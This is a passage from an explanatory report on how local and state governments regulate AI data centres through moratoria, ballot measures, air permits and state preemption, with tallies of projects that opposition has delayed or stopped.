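Residents sometimes monitor sites themselves. The photographs that led Georgia to stop VoltaGrid's work in Covington also showed that the neighbouring data centre had installed 36 of its 37 diesel generators before it had an air permit, Rives reported. The state was investigating both companies in August and could fine them.

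#### Moratoria

A moratorium gives a local government time to write rules. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a survey of the law in all 50 states, finds that courts usually defer to a moratorium if the local government can show a legitimate planning purpose. Courts most often uphold pauses of six months to a year. The DIGS Lab found that one year is the most common length and that local governments had extended at least 25 moratoriums. Several California cities and counties began with 45-day emergency measures and then extended them by months or years.

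Few of these pauses are mainly about air. DeKalb County, Georgia, is a partial exception, since its 100-day moratorium of July 2025 cited diesel generator emissions along with water, stormwater, noise and electricity rates. Greenwood (2026) notes in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that a draft ordinance in Memphis lists backup generators among the things a large data centre may need.

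Some governments act before anyone has proposed a project. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause on data centres in June 2026 while it writes environmental standards. Independence County, Arkansas, has paused them through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

The Brookings Institution's *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that officials need to use moratoriums to gather data and get more information from developers. Many moratoriums will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027, so it should soon be clearer which places have written lasting rules.

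#### Ballots

According to Hunter, voters in ten states decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. They approved 33 of the 34 that would restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would encourage them, which won an average of 20% of the vote.

The measures went beyond pauses. In Perry, Ohio, a developer that wants tax incentives must now give financial guarantees. In Janesville, Wisconsin, projects worth more than $450 million on a former car factory site need voters' approval. Somebody in these places cared enough to organise a ballot, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere, but the Gallup figures also show opposition.

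### How many projects does local opposition stop?

The best-known figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), which reports that local opposition disrupted 75 data centres worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. "Disrupted" means "blocked or delayed", but the public summary doesn't define either word, give a minimum length for a delay, or list the projects. A project that lost a month to an extra hearing might count the same as one that a council refused.

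Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI research and security-testing firm 10a Labs, calls its work objective and nonpartisan. It sells its detailed data and offers updates on the "political risks" facing data-centre projects, so it benefits when those risks look large. The count may still be right, but outsiders can't check it without buying the report.

The group's next count was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Those projects were still more than half of the large ones the group began tracking that quarter.

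Counts of outright cancellations are much smaller. The research service Heatmap Pro found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024 (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). Another tracker, Relae, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven and ruled out four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026).

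SemiAnalysis, a research firm that forecasts data-centre construction, checked the moratoria against individual projects and found little effect. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres are in places with a moratorium, but the firm expects delays to only three projects, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. It expects 38 gigawatts to open nationwide in 2027. Most moratoria do not apply to the site, permit or timeline of nearby projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The estimate leaves out a separate pause in Texas.

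| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DIGS Lab | Local moratoria in force, November 2026 | More than 300 |
| Bommarito | Local moratoria on data centres, solar, wind and batteries, to April 2026 | At least 222 |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, January to March 2026 | 75, worth $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed, April to June 2026 | 45, worth $68 billion |
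| Relae | Projects stopped, July to September 2026 | 16, worth $64 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects cancelled, 2025 | 25 |
| SemiAnalysis | Projects that moratoria will probably delay, October 2026 | 3, with 2.3 gigawatts |

Counts of local data-centre moratoria differ. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, counted 54 in a report of 29 July, according to Rives and Bennett. The DIGS Lab recorded more than that in June alone.

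SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch could both be right. SemiAnalysis looked only at moratoria and whether they would delay projects that developers already plan in those places. Data Center Watch counts every form of opposition, including lawsuits and refusals, and its count probably includes many early plans that developers might have dropped anyway. Together, their findings suggest that local bodies have stopped a fair number of proposals, but very few of the projects due to open next year.

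Local opposition can also fail. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

### Where local power stops

A county board usually can't set NOx limits for engines, because federal standards and the air agency's permit do that. A board that set its own limit without clear authority from the state would risk a lawsuit. But a developer who needs a special permit may offer cleaner engines to win votes, so the board can bargain, though only before the vote and only if it knows what to ask for.

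Many local boards are poorly equipped to review data centres. Bridges found that until recently many places classed them as warehouses or ordinary industry, and that many still have no legal definition of one. Bommarito examined the text of 348 moratoria, including those on solar, wind and batteries, and found that 59% didn't define what they paused. Few small counties employ anyone who can check the emission rates and running hours in a permit application, as an engineer at an air agency can.

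#### Money and secrecy

Data centres pay a lot of local tax. Virginia's governor put Loudoun County's revenue from them at $733 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Scott, and Meta's data centre in DeKalb, Illinois, paid $31.5 million in local taxes. A county that pays for its schools this way will find it hard to refuse the next project. Even so, Loudoun has ended by-right approval for data centres.

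Scott cites a count by the campaign group Good Jobs First, which found that 36 states subsidise data centres and only 11 disclose which companies benefit.

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements while they negotiate. Details of a planned Google data centre in Botetourt County, Virginia, including its need for 2 to 8 million gallons of water a day, became public only after a legal fight. In St. Charles, Missouri, a confidentiality agreement became one of the main grievances against a project that later collapsed. Legislators in New Jersey, Wisconsin and Oklahoma have proposed laws to force disclosure.

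The EPA's proposal on public notice would affect local bodies most directly where officials have agreed to keep project details confidential. An air permit application lists the engines, their size and their fuel, even when the developer has asked the council not to disclose them. If a state stopped publishing minor permit applications, residents would lose a way to learn these details.

#### State override

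Cities and counties have only the powers their state gives them. About 31 states apply some form of "Dillon's Rule", under which a local government may do only what the state has expressly allowed or clearly implied.

Virginia strictly applies Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers the state grants them. In 1975 its Supreme Court struck down Fairfax County's freeze on development applications, and Bommarito lists Virginia and Pennsylvania as the two states where local moratoria are unlawful. Loudoun County, which has more data centres than anywhere else, concluded that it could not impose a moratorium as hundreds of other places have. It instead required each project to apply for a special exception, which took longer to set up than a moratorium.

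Texas counties also have few options, and developers have threatened legal action against rural counties that try to regulate data centres (Arauz Peña, 2026, *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*). Texas cities have more power. San Marcos became the first to ban data centres through its zoning, and state senator Paul Bettencourt then promised a legal challenge (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

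West Virginia has gone furthest in limiting local oversight. A 2025 law, House Bill 2014, set up a state programme for data centres and for "microgrids", local power networks that can supply them. It bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise and similar rules to projects that the state certifies. County officials there and in Texas have little say over data centres but still have to answer to angry residents, according to the National Association of Counties article *County leaders push for a voice in data center regulation authority* (2026).

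Other legislatures could follow. In 2025 they considered 511 bills to override counties' land-use powers and passed 138 (Dunn 2026, *States introduced more than 500 bills preempting county land-use authority in 2025*). This is evidence that states are willing to override counties, but not that they will do so for data centres, since housing was the most common subject and only 28 of the bills were about energy. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) predicts that states mostly won't, because data centres are so unpopular. That seems reasonable after the November ballots, at least for states without a law like West Virginia's.

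### States tighten, loosen and hold still

If the EPA's changes shift oversight anywhere, it is to the states, and the states are moving in different directions.

New York has taken one of the strongest steps. On 14 July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused some state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year while the state writes rules, according to *Pausing Progress?*, an article from the engineering trade group ACEC. Virginia now requires much cleaner generators at new data centres. Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data-centre projects and a pause on connecting them to the grid.

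Many attempts to ban or pause data centre construction fail or stall. Lawmakers in 15 states were considering such measures in July. Maine's legislature passed one for sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project that the town of Jay wanted. A statewide rule can override local wishes whether a town wants a data centre or opposes one.

#### South Carolina's exemptions

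South Carolina is loosening its rules, though less than it first appears. On 6 November 2026 the EPA signed a rule approving new exemptions from the state's construction permits. The exemptions should take effect in mid-December. A source will not need a permit if its total potential to emit, without pollution controls, is below five tons a year each of NOx, sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide. The cut-off for particles rises from one pound an hour to five tons a year, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA partially approves South Carolina air permit and NOx control changes* (2026).

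The two particle limits, one pound an hour and five tons a year, are almost the same for equipment that runs all year, because a pound an hour adds up to 4.4 tons. They are very different for equipment that seldom runs. At 500 hours a year, the five-ton limit allows 20 pounds an hour.

Large data centres won't benefit from the exemption because of its NOx limit. One 2,750-kilowatt Tier 2 generator would emit nearly 10 tons of NOx in 500 hours, which is enough to require a permit. The exemption might help an office building with one small generator.

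The EPA first proposed to approve parts of these changes in August 2017, so South Carolina waited more than nine years. The EPA also left undecided some of the state's requested changes to public participation in minor permits. If other states' plans move at that speed, the effects of the EPA's notice proposal will arrive slowly and at different times, though the agency could move faster on changes it favours.

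#### States that can't exceed the federal minimum

According to the Environmental Protection Network, many state agencies would gain no real discretion because state law forbids them to be stricter than the federal minimum. The EPA's argument that each state can choose is weakest in those states. Such laws usually bind the agency but not the legislature, which could still pass a stricter rule, as Virginia's did for generators.

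#### Staff and money

An agency needs enough staff to use its discretion. In 2019 the Environmental Integrity Project found that 40 states had cut staff at their environmental agencies over the previous decade, by about 4,400 jobs in all. The count includes water and waste staff as well as air staff and predates the AI building boom, so it does not show how many permit engineers the agencies have now.

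The workload has grown since, and in 2025 Texas issued about 30 air authorisations every working day. The EPA justifies dropping mandatory notice partly by citing air agencies' complaints that they lack staff and money. If those complaints are true, they are also a reason not to rely on the agencies to catch more mistakes alone, while the EPA itself has fewer people.

### What local control of AI infrastructure covers

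Together, local and state bodies can decide where a data centre goes, how close it may be to homes, how loud it may be, what engines it runs and whether it can connect to the grid, but none of these decisions depends on what the computers do.

The new rules set their size limits by electricity use. New York's pause applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more, and Montgomery County, Maryland, has an 18-month moratorium that starts at 25 megawatts. The rules treat a site that trains an advanced AI model the same as one that stores films if both draw the same power.

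Local refusals could slow AI development by making sites scarcer and more expensive. But a county can't tell from a company's generators how carefully it develops AI, so refusals could slow careful and reckless companies alike. A developer can also move the project to another county, since training a model rarely requires the computers to be near the people who will use it.

A White House executive order asked officials to draft a law that would override state AI rules conflicting with the administration's approach. It told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on data-centre infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*. If Congress passed such a law, states and their local bodies would keep their authority over the buildings and power plants but lose much of their authority over the AI systems inside.
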